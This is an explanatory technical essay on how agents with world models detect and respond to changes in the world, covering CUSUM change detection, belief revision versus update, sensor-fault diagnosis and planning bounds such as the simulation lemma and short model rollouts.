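The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, b.

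If the robot is watching for a fall in the door's chance of opening from 0.9 to 0.5, a stuck door adds ln(0.5 / 0.1), or 1.61, to W, and an open door subtracts 0.59. While the chance is still 0.9, W loses 0.37 per trip on average, so it spends most of its time at or near zero. Resetting W to zero whenever it would go negative, like the switching rate in Fixed Share, keeps a long good record from outweighing new evidence of a change.

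Setting the threshold b to ln T limits false alarms in an unchanged world to at most one every T observations on average. For T = 10,000, b is 9.21. Six failures in a row are enough to reach this threshold, and so are seven failures in any ten trips.

Once the door has changed, W grows on each trip by an average of

D = Σ p_new(x) × ln(p_new(x) / p_old(x))

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old. For a fall to 0.5, it is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or 0.51 nats, which is also the extra loss per trip of a forecaster that stays at 0.9. The detection delay, the number of observations between the change and the alarm, is roughly b / D. In this case it is 9.21 / 0.51, or about 18 trips. This is a first-order rule. It ignores the resets and the amount by which W overshoots the threshold, both of which matter less when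 the threshold is high.

The table applies the rule to other changes, with the test tuned to the right new value each time.

| New chance of opening | D (nats per try) | Tries to detect | Faster route after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 5 | Corridor |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 18 | Corridor |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 60 | Door |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 210 | Door |
| 0.85 | 0.012 | 750 | Door |

The fall to 0.85 takes 750 tries to detect, but it does the robot little harm, because the door is still the faster route. Changes that are hard to detect are often harmless, though not when a rare outcome is very harmful. Suppose the robot's chance of hitting someone rises from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 100. D is then only 0.014, so the alarm would take about 650 trips to go off, and the robot would hit six or seven people in that time.

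Reducing false alarms adds little delay, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of T. Cutting them from one in 10,000 tries to one in a million raises the delay from 18 trips to 27. CUSUM is also much faster than counting consecutive failures. With the same limit on false alarms, it detects a fall to 0.5 in about 23 trips, while the rule of five failures in a row takes 62. Counting consecutive failures is the CUSUM test for a door that never opens, since one success rules out that hypothesis and resets the sum.

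The test works less well if it is tuned to the wrong change. If it is tuned to 0.5 and the door's chance of opening has actually fallen to 0.85, W still tends to shrink, and any alarm would be due to chance. The same is true of any fall that leaves the chance of opening above about 0.73. A test tuned to 0.85 would detect a fall to 0.5, but it would take 53 trips instead of 18. The robot could run several tests side by side, but this would produce more false alarms in total. Statisticians have also developed versions that estimate the new probabilities from recent data. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) mentions one such scheme, published by Lai in 1998.

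### The best possible delay

In the 1960s Shiryaev worked out how an agent should detect a change when it knows the hazard rate and the probability of each observation before and after the change. The agent should use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the change has already happened, and raise an alarm when this probability passes a fixed level. Among all rules with the same limit on the probability of a false alarm, this one has the shortest average delay. The calculation resembles the run-length method, except that it assumes a single change to known probabilities.

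Shiryaev's solution also shows that knowing the hazard rate, or how often doors break, is most useful for the changes that are hardest to detect. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, the delay is inversely proportional to D − ln(1 − h), where h is the hazard rate. If h is 0.01, the second term adds about 0.01. That barely changes the total for a fall to 0.5, where D is 0.51, but nearly doubles it for a fall to 0.85.

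In 1971 Lorden dropped the hazard rate and measured a test by its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful run of observations. He proved that, when false alarms are rare, no test can reduce this delay much below ln T / D, and that CUSUM achieves this limit. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, however frequent the false alarms. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) credits Ritov with a different proof in 1990.

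The mail robot's delay of about 18 trips is therefore due to how little evidence each trip provides, and a better test would not remove it. To detect the change sooner, the robot would have to accept more false alarms or make more informative observations. For instance, measuring how hard it has to push the door might reveal much more about the hinge on each trip than recording only success or failure.

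These proofs assume the observations are independent and both sets of probabilities are known exactly. Lai later extended the approximate result to observations that depend on earlier ones. An agent with a learned dynamics model still has only an estimate of the old probabilities, and usually has no estimate of the new ones.

### Detectors inside learned agents

In *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021) built CUSUM into an agent that faces a series of different worlds. For each world it has met, the agent keeps an ensemble of networks that predicts the next state and reward, along with the likely size of its error. At every step the agent updates a running sum for each stored world, comparing how well that world's ensemble and the current one predicted what happened. If a world's sum passes the threshold, the agent switches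 to the policy it learned for that world.

The agent also has to recognise new worlds, for which it has no predictions. Alegre and colleagues compare the current model with an imaginary one that always misses the observation by a fixed number of standard deviations. If the current model's errors stay larger than that, the sum for a new world grows, and the agent eventually starts a new ensemble. The designer chooses the fixed number, which sets the smallest change worth detecting.

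They tested the agent on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and changed its world by disabling or reversing a joint, adding wind, or setting a new target speed. Although they used a very cautious threshold of 100, the agent detected joint failures and new target speeds within a few steps. The mail robot would need nearly 200 trips to reach that threshold after a fall to 0.5. Detection is much faster in Half-Cheetah because every step supplies many precise measurements, which makes D far larger. In a test where the world changed every 25 steps, the trained agent earned almost as much reward as one that knew the right policy for every world and learned of each change immediately.

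The agent did not treat the wind as a new world. According to Alegre and colleagues, the wind affected the robot's movements too little to matter, and the old policy lost little reward. The agent also suspends its test for a warm-up period in each new world, until its new ensemble's disagreement has fallen. Using disagreement this way is sensible because it can show that a model needs more data, though it cannot show that the world has changed. The agent would miss a second change during the warm-up.

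Choosing a threshold and a smallest change requires some idea of what to expect. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tried to do without either. Their method uses DreamerV2, whose world model estimates the hidden state of the world from its memory of recent events and the current image. They calculate this estimate in four ways: from both sources, from memory alone, from the image alone, and from neither. They then measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the full estimate from each of the other three, and raise an alarm if

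D(memory alone) + D(image alone) > D(neither)

In a familiar world, the model makes nearly the same estimate from memory alone or the image alone as it does from both together, so the left side is small. If the world changes, predictions from memory are wrong or the image becomes hard to interpret, and the left side grows. The method has no threshold to tune, but this also means a designer cannot choose how many false alarms to accept.

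Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their method with RIQN, an earlier detector that applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of an ensemble. In unchanged worlds, their method had a false-alarm rate of 1% or less in every test. RIQN averaged 31% in Atari games and 28% in simulated control tasks, even after tuning. When the researchers swapped the floors in the game Kangaroo, their method took 10 steps on average to detect the change, while RIQN took 166. RIQN was faster in some of the control tasks, though in one of them its false-alarm rate was 68%.

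The new method did worst when the researchers altered the damping in a four-legged robot's joints, a change that was quiet in the strict sense. The method's AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing, and it took about 90 to 110 steps to raise an alarm. RIQN and a third method scored even lower. All three worked from images, and stiffer joints look the same as loose ones until the robot moves. Changes in friction were easier to detect for a walking robot, with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

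Some alarms came from gaps in training. One agent had learned to go through a door from left to right and had seldom seen it from behind. In a test where the real change was a goal that no longer worked, the method flagged the view from behind the door and classified only 49% of cases correctly. After the agent had trained from both sides, the method classified 91% correctly.

### Slow drift and false calm

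Most of these tests used sudden changes. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied slow ones in four simulated bodies: Half-Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. Hong trained a policy and a simple dynamics model for each body. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and after the first 300, Hong added a false offset to the velocity readings. In one version the offset grew by ε at every step. In the other it followed a sine wave that repeated every 100 steps and never exceeded ε.

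The drift was therefore in the observations and not in the dynamics, as if the mail robot's camera were slowly slipping out of line.

Hong used three families of detector based on the dynamics model's prediction error. The first detected a rise in the error's running average, the second a rise in its variance, and the third a run of unusually large errors. When drift grew steadily, all three had a sharp threshold in ε, below which they almost never detected the drift and slightly above which they almost always did. For Half-Cheetah, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the settings of the running-average detector. A larger and more accurate dynamics model did not lower the threshold, because the detector measured errors relative to their normal variation, which shrank as the model improved.

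Drift was also no easier to detect in bodies with more accurate models. Hopper's model had the smallest prediction errors of the four, yet its threshold was the highest, from 0.007 to 0.012. Hopper also often fell before any alarm. At ε = 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is inherently unstable and fell in about half of episodes with almost no drift, but falling before the alarm is still a serious problem for any detector that depends on accumulating errors.

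None of the detectors caught the sine-wave drift, even with ε at its maximum of 0.5. Hong argues that the positive and negative offsets cancel out, so no detector based on prediction error could find such a drift. The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. At the same ε, the sine-wave drift is much smaller than the steady drift. With ε = 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the sine wave never exceeds 0.01. The misses at ε = 0.5 are better evidence for Hong's claim, because a steady drift of similar size was detectable in some bodies. But Hong's prediction error is a squared distance, so positive and negative errors should not cancel. The detectors also found nothing in Walker2d, which is odd because they raised false alarms there in 12 to 44% of episodes with almost no drift.

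Hong also tried CUSUM, which gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift. Hong concludes that such tests are unsuited to world models, because a world model's errors vary over time even when the world hasn't changed. Similarly, eight of Mittag and colleagues' fifteen detectors seemed to find a change in normal runs, because their scores tended to rise as a run went on. But CUSUM worked well for Alegre and colleagues. Their networks predicted the likely size of their own errors in each state, so a large error in a state that is always hard to predict did not count as evidence of a change. This probably explains much of why their results with CUSUM differed from Hong's.

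The best evidence on slow drift in the dynamics themselves comes from the lunar lander test in *OOD-RL-Bench*, where one fault made the lander's movements grow larger over 200 steps. PEDM distinguished the drifting runs from normal ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87. But its designers had set the alarm threshold at the highest score in normal validation data. The runs had only 334 steps left when the drift began, and the alarm came 326 steps later on average.

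## Deciding what an anomaly shows

CUSUM and similar tests can detect that an agent's predictions are failing, but they do not identify the cause. The world may have changed, but there are other possible causes, which call for different responses. Suppose the mail robot relies on a door-frame switch that reads "open" or "shut", and it has read "shut" on four trips in a row. This is an anomaly, an observation to which the robot's model gave a low probability. It has at least six possible explanations.

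| Explanation | What happened | What the robot should change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The door still opens nine times in ten, and the robot was unlucky | Nothing |
| A faulty sensor | The door opened, but the switch is stuck on "shut" | Its trust in the switch |
| An unseen fact | Someone left a crate behind the door | Its beliefs about what is behind the door |
| A changed law | The hinge bent, so the same push opens the door less often | Its dynamics model, from now on |
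| A model that was always wrong | The door has always jammed in wet weather, but the first 1,000 tries were in a dry season | Its dynamics model, for the past as well as the future |
| A deceiver | Someone is faking the readings to keep the robot away | Its trust in anything that person could tamper with |

If the robot's model covered the condition of hinges, a bent hinge would count as an unseen fact, like the crate. Deception is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a capable deceiver can produce almost any observation. But an agent can also be too quick to suspect deception, as when language models mistake real events for tests.

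### Revising a belief and updating it

Logicians distinguish between correcting a belief that was wrong and changing one because the world has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) call the first revision and the second update. The AGM rules, published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985, are the best-known rules for changing beliefs. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that these rules need drastic changes before they can describe update.

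*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example in which revision and update lead to different conclusions. An agent outside two rooms, A and B, believes that the lights are either on in both rooms or off in both. Each room has a motion sensor that turns on its light when anyone enters. If nobody has entered either room and a camera shows that the light in B is on, the agent should conclude that the light in A is on too. But if the agent sees a robot enter B, it should conclude that the light in B is now on and that the light in A could still be on or off.

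In both cases the agent starts with two possible situations, "both on" and "both off", and learns that B's light is on. When it revises, it keeps the situations that fit the new information, so only "both on" remains. When it updates, it works out how each situation would have changed. "Both on" stays the same, "both off" becomes "A off, B on", and the agent keeps both results.

The choice makes a large difference to the mail robot's estimate of whether the door will open. If the door has not changed, four failures leave the robot's running average at 0.896. If the door changed just before them, the old record no longer applies, and starting again from a uniform prior with only the four failures gives a 1/6 chance (0.17) that the door will open.

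### What an observation leaves open

The failures do not show whether the robot should revise or update, and sometimes an agent should do both. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) describes a warehouse agent that believes it is snowing on Route 1 and expects its trucks to be late. When one truck arrives on time, the agent has to update its beliefs, because the truck is now at the warehouse, but it also has to explain why the truck wasn't late. If it is more plausible that it never snowed than that the truck sped through the snow, the agent should revise its belief about the weather and expect the other trucks to be on time too.

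Boutilier gives each explanation a score for implausibility, with 0 for what the agent expects. An explanation's score is the sum of the scores for its initial situation, event and outcome, much as its probability would be the product of three probabilities. In one example, a woman believes that she left her book on the patio (score 0), though it could be indoors (score 1). Rain has a score of 1 and the garden sprinkler has a score of 2. She learns that the grass is wet but the book is dry. Rain would have soaked a book on the patio, so the two best explanations are that the book is on the patio and the sprinkler came on (0 + 2), or that the book is indoors and it rained (1 + 1). These are equally plausible, so she no longer knows where the book is. If the sprinkler had a score of 3, she would conclude that the book had been indoors all along.

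In another of Boutilier's examples, a strip of litmus paper that should turn red in an acid and blue in a base turns green. Either the test failed or the beaker contains some strange substance, and the agent should believe whichever is less rare. The method does not cover changed laws because it takes the effects of each event as fixed. An agent using it could conclude that it had not rained, but not that rain had stopped making things wet. Boutilier notes that little work had yet been done on revising beliefs about a system's dynamics.

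AGM also requires an agent to accept any new information it uses to revise its beliefs. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern (1998), in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, reject this rule for agents with noisy sensors, because an observation can be false. If the robot's switch reads "shut", the probability that the door is shut depends on how likely that was beforehand and how reliable the switch is. One reading may be too weak to overturn a firm belief, but it still makes the agent readier to accept later readings that agree with it. An agent that always accepted its latest reading would ignore the earlier ones, even if twice as many of them had contradicted it.

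This account allows for unreliable observations but assumes that the world doesn't change, while *Generalized Update* allows for change but assumes that observations are reliable. Boutilier later allowed for both in *A Unified Model of Qualitative Belief Change*.

Bonanno's semantics helps to explain why formal rules cannot make the choice for the agent. It represents beliefs as a set of possible situations, with a function that takes a situation and a supposition and picks out the closest situations in which the supposition is true. When the agent learns that the light in B is on, it comes to believe whatever it already thought would be true if that light were on. Revision and update both fit this scheme, and differ mainly in which situations count as closest. Revision gives priority to situations that the agent already thought possible, so it moves from "both off" to "both on", while update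 moves to "A off, B on". Neither set of rules refers to whether the world has changed. Bonanno suggests that a better theory might attach a time to each statement, so that an agent could represent change directly.

Bonanno also argues that both sets of rules can describe supposing something rather than learning it. Suppose you believe that your colleague Louis is afraid of social gatherings and stayed away from last night's party. If you suppose that he went, you would expect him to have been anxious and left early. But if you learned that he went, you might decide that you had been wrong about his fear. Similarly, when an agent plans with a dynamics model, it supposes that it will take some action and relies on the model to predict the result. But when a prediction fails, the model itself may be wrong.

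### A broken door or a broken switch

An agent that can assign probabilities to the explanations can compare them with Bayes' rule. Suppose that before the four failures, the robot assigns a probability of 0.01 to the door having changed and 0.002 to the switch being stuck on "shut", which leaves 0.988 for both working normally. If the door has changed, the robot treats every new chance of opening from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

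| Explanation | Prior | Probability of four "shut" readings | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed door | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 49% |
| Stuck switch | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 | 49% |
| Chance | 0.988 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2% |

When the robot assumed its readings were correct, with the same prior for a change, four failures gave a 95% probability that the door had changed. Allowing for a rare sensor fault cuts that probability almost in half. Averaging over the explanations gives a 0.54 chance that the door will open, which is far from the chance under either leading explanation. The chance is about 0.17 if the door has changed, and still 0.9 if the door is sound and the switch is stuck.

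Further readings from the same switch help only slowly. After k "shut" readings in a row, the odds of a stuck switch against a changed door are (k + 1) / 5. They reach 2 to 1 after nine readings and 10 to 1 after 49. The odds shift at all only because most changed doors would open occasionally. If someone had bricked up the doorway, the robot would get the same readings as from a stuck switch, however many it took. But a single "open" reading would rule out a switch that was permanently stuck on "shut".

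An independent check is much more informative. Suppose a ceiling camera photographed the fourth try, and the robot can tell from the picture whether the door opened, with 95% accuracy. If the door has changed and the switch works, the door was shut, so the robot has a 0.95 chance of judging it shut. If the switch is stuck, the door still opens nine times in ten, so the chance of a "shut" judgement is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.14. A "shut" judgement gives odds of 0.95 / 0.14, or about 7 to 1, for a changed door. An "open" judgement gives odds of 0.86 / 0.05, or about 17 to 1, for a stuck switch. The robot would need about 80 more "shut" readings to reach 17 to 1 with the switch alone.

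The check is this useful only if the camera and the switch fail independently, and a deceiver might control both. If the robot gave a prior probability of 0.0001 to someone faking its readings, this would be about as likely an explanation as chance after four failures. A photograph of a shut door would not count against it, because the deceiver might have faked that too.

An agent can also test an explanation by checking its other consequences. In Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, a warehouse agent attributes a late truck to snow and therefore expects other trucks on the same route to be late. If one of them arrives on time, snow is no longer a plausible explanation. If damp has made the robot's door swell, other wooden doors nearby should be sticking too. If the switch is stuck, it will read "shut" even when a caretaker props the door open.

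### Where the blame falls

Astronomers have faced the same choice between explanations. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. Mercury's orbit also turned about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's laws predicted, so astronomers looked for another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. There was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with new laws, the general theory of relativity.

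In a third case, the Moon seemed to be speeding up by more than Newton's laws allowed. The error came from the astronomers' clock, because they measured time by the Earth's rotation, which the tides slow.

An unseen object caused the anomaly in Uranus's motion, an instrument caused the Moon's, and errors in Newton's laws caused Mercury's. Those laws had always been slightly wrong, rather than becoming wrong in 1915, so Mercury's anomaly called for revision rather than update.

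No simple rule would have given the right answer in all three cases. One common rule is to give up beliefs about particular facts before beliefs about laws, because laws explain more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes this as the basic idea behind Gärdenfors's proposal that an agent rank its beliefs by value and give up the least valuable first. The rule works for Uranus and the Moon but fails for Mercury. Under the opposite rule, astronomers would have abandoned Newton's laws just before using them to find Neptune. Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as evidence that hypotheses added to save a theory can also lead to discoveries.

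Philosophers call this Duhem's problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*). If the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of them is wrong. Scientists need further knowledge to decide which.

In 1979 Jon Dorling used the Moon to show how Bayes' rule can divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption needed to derive the prediction. The theory is Newton's, and the auxiliary hypothesis is that the Earth rotates steadily enough to serve as a clock. Suppose the two are independent, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6.

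| Newton's laws | Steady rotation | Prior | Probability of the anomaly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

After the anomaly, the probability of Newton's laws is still 0.897, but that of a steady rotation has fallen to 0.003, so the anomaly counts almost entirely against the clock. This result depends heavily on the 0.001 in the third row, which assumes that no rival to Newton's theory made the anomaly at all likely. If that figure were 0.5, the probability of Newton's laws would fall to 0.36, while that of a steady rotation would stay at 0.6, its value before the anomaly. Astronomers were in a similar position with Mercury once general relativity had accounted for its orbit.

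Critics object that this approach only replaces the question of where the blame falls with the question of how to justify the probabilities. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem cannot be solved, and offers another. It isolates the effect of learning that the theory T and the auxiliary hypothesis A are not both true. The new probability of the theory is

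P(T) × (1 − P(A | T)) / (1 − P(A | T) × P(T))

With the same priors, the probability of Newton's laws falls from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of the steady rotation falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The less certain hypothesis still loses much more probability, and the calculation doesn't require the disputed figures for how likely the anomaly was under each combination. But it leaves out whether a rival theory predicted the anomaly, which was crucial for Mercury.

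The objection about probabilities is less serious for a robot. Nobody has statistics on how often well-tested laws of physics turn out to be wrong, but maintenance records can show how often doors and switches break. The conclusion depends heavily on these rates. If switches got stuck ten times as often as in the door example, a stuck switch would be ten times as probable as a changed door after four "shut" readings.

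### Ignoring a surprising sensor

An agent with a world model can try to identify faulty sensors by how much their readings surprise the model. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, with code released as WISER. The method uses DreamerV3 and measures surprise as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's full estimate of the hidden state from its prediction based on memory alone. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues used this divergence, among others, to detect changes in the world, but in WISER a large divergence is a reason to distrust the sensor.

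The agent calculates the surprise for each sensor separately. It then switches sensors off one by one, starting with the most surprising, and recalculates the surprise each time. It acts on the combination of sensors with the least surprise. The researchers hid sensors at random during training so that a missing sensor would not itself raise the surprise.

They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, corrupting up to five sensors with random noise, glare, unstable brightness or delayed images, but always leaving at least one sensor working. As more sensors failed, an ordinary DreamerV3 agent's scores often fell to around zero or below. The new method generally scored highest and its scores dropped little, although delayed images lowered every agent's scores.

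Zollicoffer and colleagues also made a version for agents with a single camera. It compares each image with the world model's reconstruction of it, and flags the image if the error is more than five standard deviations above normal. The agent first tries to clean up a flagged image. If this fails, it ignores the image and relies on the world model's predictions until it gets an image it can accept. This version scored highest under every kind of corruption in a four-lane driving task. However, the agent's predictions can drift from the true situation while it ignores its camera.

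One of their comparisons shows the appeal of a general measure such as surprise. They corrupted three quarters of the images with either random noise or glare. An agent that rejected images using a classifier trained on random noise averaged 572 points with noise but −578 with glare. An agent that used surprise instead averaged 242 with noise and 100 with glare, so it did worse on the fault the classifier had learned to recognise but better on one that neither agent had been prepared for.

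In the driving tests, the researchers corrupted the sensors but did not change the world. A real change is also surprising, so an agent that ignores surprising readings may ignore the evidence for it. This is the confusion between noise and change that Piray and Daw studied in learning. Suppose the mail robot had two switches on its door, one working and one stuck on "open", and the hinge then bent. The robot's model would still predict that the door will open, so the working switch's readings would often be surprising and the stuck switch's never would. By choosing the least surprising combination, the robot would keep the stuck switch and discard the working one. The method is also biased towards uninformative sensors in general, because a reading that adds nothing to the model's prediction produces no surprise.

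Zollicoffer and colleagues included some real changes in a side experiment with the game Crafter. They made certain cows attack the player as zombies do, and classed this as "semantic noise". Their agent had six different views of the game, and it seemed to behave more predictably and score better when it used only the least surprising view. But the cows really had become dangerous, and because the method doesn't retrain the world model, the agent would have kept planning with a model that had learned cows were harmless.

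The single-camera version is less likely to hide a change in dynamics. It checks each image without using the agent's memory of what came before, so it rejects images that look strange, not events the model failed to predict. The robot would accept a picture of a shut door because it looks normal. But if someone repainted the corridor, the robot might reject accurate images for as long as the new paint lasted.

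To avoid suppressing evidence of a real change, an agent can compare its sensors. If only the switch has failed, the camera's pictures and the force needed to push the door should be as predictable as before, whereas a bent hinge should affect all three. The agent can also look for patterns over time. A new model can learn how a changed door behaves but cannot learn to predict random noise. However, it can also learn the constant reading of a stuck switch. Both tests require the agent to store the readings it ignores so that they can count as evidence later. Boutilier and colleagues recommend this for observations that an agent does not at first believe. If a new model fitted to the ignored readings predicts the next ones well, and an independent sensor agrees with them, the agent should start using those readings again.

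## Planning with a model that may be out of date

The mail robot needs time to work out whether a door or a switch has failed, but it still has mail to deliver in the meantime, so it has to plan with a model that may be wrong. How cautious it should be depends on how bad the results could be if the model is wrong.

### The simulation lemma

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. The simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002) limits how far a model's errors can distort its predictions. It compares a fixed policy's real value, V, with the value the model predicts, V̂. Here the model has the correct rewards and every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1 / (1 − γ).

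In the lemma, the model's transition probabilities, P̂, differ from the real ones, P, by at most d in total variation in every state. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to the same event. If the model gives the door a 0.9 chance of opening and the true chance is 0.5, the total variation is 0.4.

A state's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Subtracting V̂ from V cancels the reward, and the rest splits into two parts:

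V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the effect of one wrong prediction. At worst, the model moves a share d of the probability from the best possible next state to the worst, which changes the average by at most d / (1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the errors at the next step, so it cannot exceed the largest error in any state, E. Therefore E ≤ γd / (1 − γ) + γE, which gives

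E ≤ γd / (1 − γ)²

If d is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the predicted value can be wrong by at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 99 out of 100, so the agent might learn almost nothing about the long run from a model that is 99% right at every step.

The true worst case is less extreme. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They show instead that the real and predicted distributions over states must still overlap by at least (1 − d)ᵗ after t steps. The largest possible error is then

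1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − d))

This limit is 0.83 for γ = 0.9 and 49.7 for γ = 0.99. A simple example reaches it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it is upright and nothing once it has fallen over. Its model predicts that it will never fall, but a worn wheel now gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step, and it can't get up. With γ = 0.99, the robot expects 100 points but gets about 50 on average.

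Most changes do less damage because they affect only a few states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces d with the average error over the states the policy visits, but doubles the bound. If the model is completely wrong about one state, and the policy spends one step in 1,000 there, the average error is at most 0.001. The bound is then 0.18 out of 10 for γ = 0.9, but about 20 out of 100 for γ = 0.99, since even a rare visit could trap the agent permanently.

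An agent can miss opportunities because its model is wrong about a state, even if it seldom visits that state. A robot that never learned that the door was repaired will keep using the corridor, predicting each trip perfectly but losing time on every one. Lobel and Parr bound this kind of loss at twice the largest error in value, because the model could overrate the policy the agent chose and underrate the best one.

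### Trusting the model for only a few steps

Errors accumulate over a long plan, so an agent can limit them by using its model for only a few steps at a time. With an error of 0.01 per step, the real and predicted distributions overlap by at least 95% after five steps, but the guarantee falls to 13% after 200 steps and below 1% after 500.

Researchers call an imagined sequence of steps a rollout. By 2019 many methods trained policies on rollouts that began at the start of the task. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, took real states from the replay buffer instead, and imagined only a few steps onward from each. For rollouts of k steps, their bound on the gap between the policy's real and imagined returns simplifies to

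2r / (1 − γ) × [γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m]

Here r is the largest reward, ε_m is the model's error per step, and ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that gathered the data. Longer rollouts shrink the first term by showing the agent more of what its new policy would do, but they increase the second by adding model error. Another step is worthwhile if γᵏ ε_π exceeds ε_m. If γ is 0.9, ε_π is 0.1 and ε_m is 0.05, the best length is seven steps. If ε_m is instead 0.1 or more, the agent should not use the model.

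Short rollouts worked very well in tests on simulated robots. On the four-legged Ant, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method after three million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and rollouts of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from.

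These bodies obeyed the same laws throughout, but after a change it did not observe, an agent may not know that its model error ε_m has risen. Janner and colleagues suggest estimating ε_m by testing the model on data held back from training, but if those data predate the change, the test won't detect the rise. A short rollout also doesn't protect against a large error in its first step. The mail robot, for example, chooses its route by predicting only whether the door will open, and its model gets that prediction wrong.

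The end of a short rollout can also mislead, because the agent has to estimate the value of the state it has reached. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) argues that the agent may rarely or never reach an imagined state, so its estimated value can be arbitrary. Planning then spreads this value to real states. The paper proposes running a model backwards from states the agent has observed, so that every update relies on the value of a real state. After an unnoticed change, however, the estimated value of even a familiar state may be outdated.

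Later methods vary the length of each rollout. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) stops a rollout when the networks in an ensemble disagree too much. The threshold adapts to the ensemble's usual disagreement one step from real data, and no rollout exceeds ten steps. The method learned faster than Janner and colleagues' method on most of the simulated bodies. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) separates the randomness of the world from the uncertainty of the model. It adds up the information lost to the model's uncertainty along the rollout and stops when the total is too high. This allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps on Hopper that stayed close to real behaviour, although learning was unstable on a humanoid body.

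Both methods assume that a model is accurate where its networks agree. A quiet change breaks that assumption. The robot's five models of the door still agree after the hinge bends, so neither method would stop a rollout there.

Retraining on new data may not help for a long time. After 1,000 tries at the changed door, models fitted to random samples of all the robot's data would all give about a 0.7 chance of the door opening, the same as the running average, when the true chance is 0.5. A method that separates the world's randomness from the model's uncertainty would treat the conflict between old and new data as randomness. It would assign high confidence to an estimate that was never correct, before or after the change, that the door sticks three times in ten.

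A world model that plans from a single image gets no information about a change in dynamics, so *Nothing to Disagree About* suggests estimating the dynamics from recent history. In one earlier system, a legged robot inferred friction, load and terrain from about half a second of its own movements.

An agent can also limit the data it uses to estimate its uncertainty. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) shows that, when the dynamics vary, the calibration of this estimate depends on how much old data the agent keeps. Its method either resets the data or uses a sliding window. If the mail robot kept only its last 100 tries, its estimate would reflect the new door after 100 more tries, but its standard error would be about 0.05 instead of 0.01.

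### Planning for the worst case

An agent that cannot tell which model is right can plan for a set of them. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a set of possible transition probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across that set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the framework to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The same worst-case rule is central to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses may leave out the true world.

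The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = min Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

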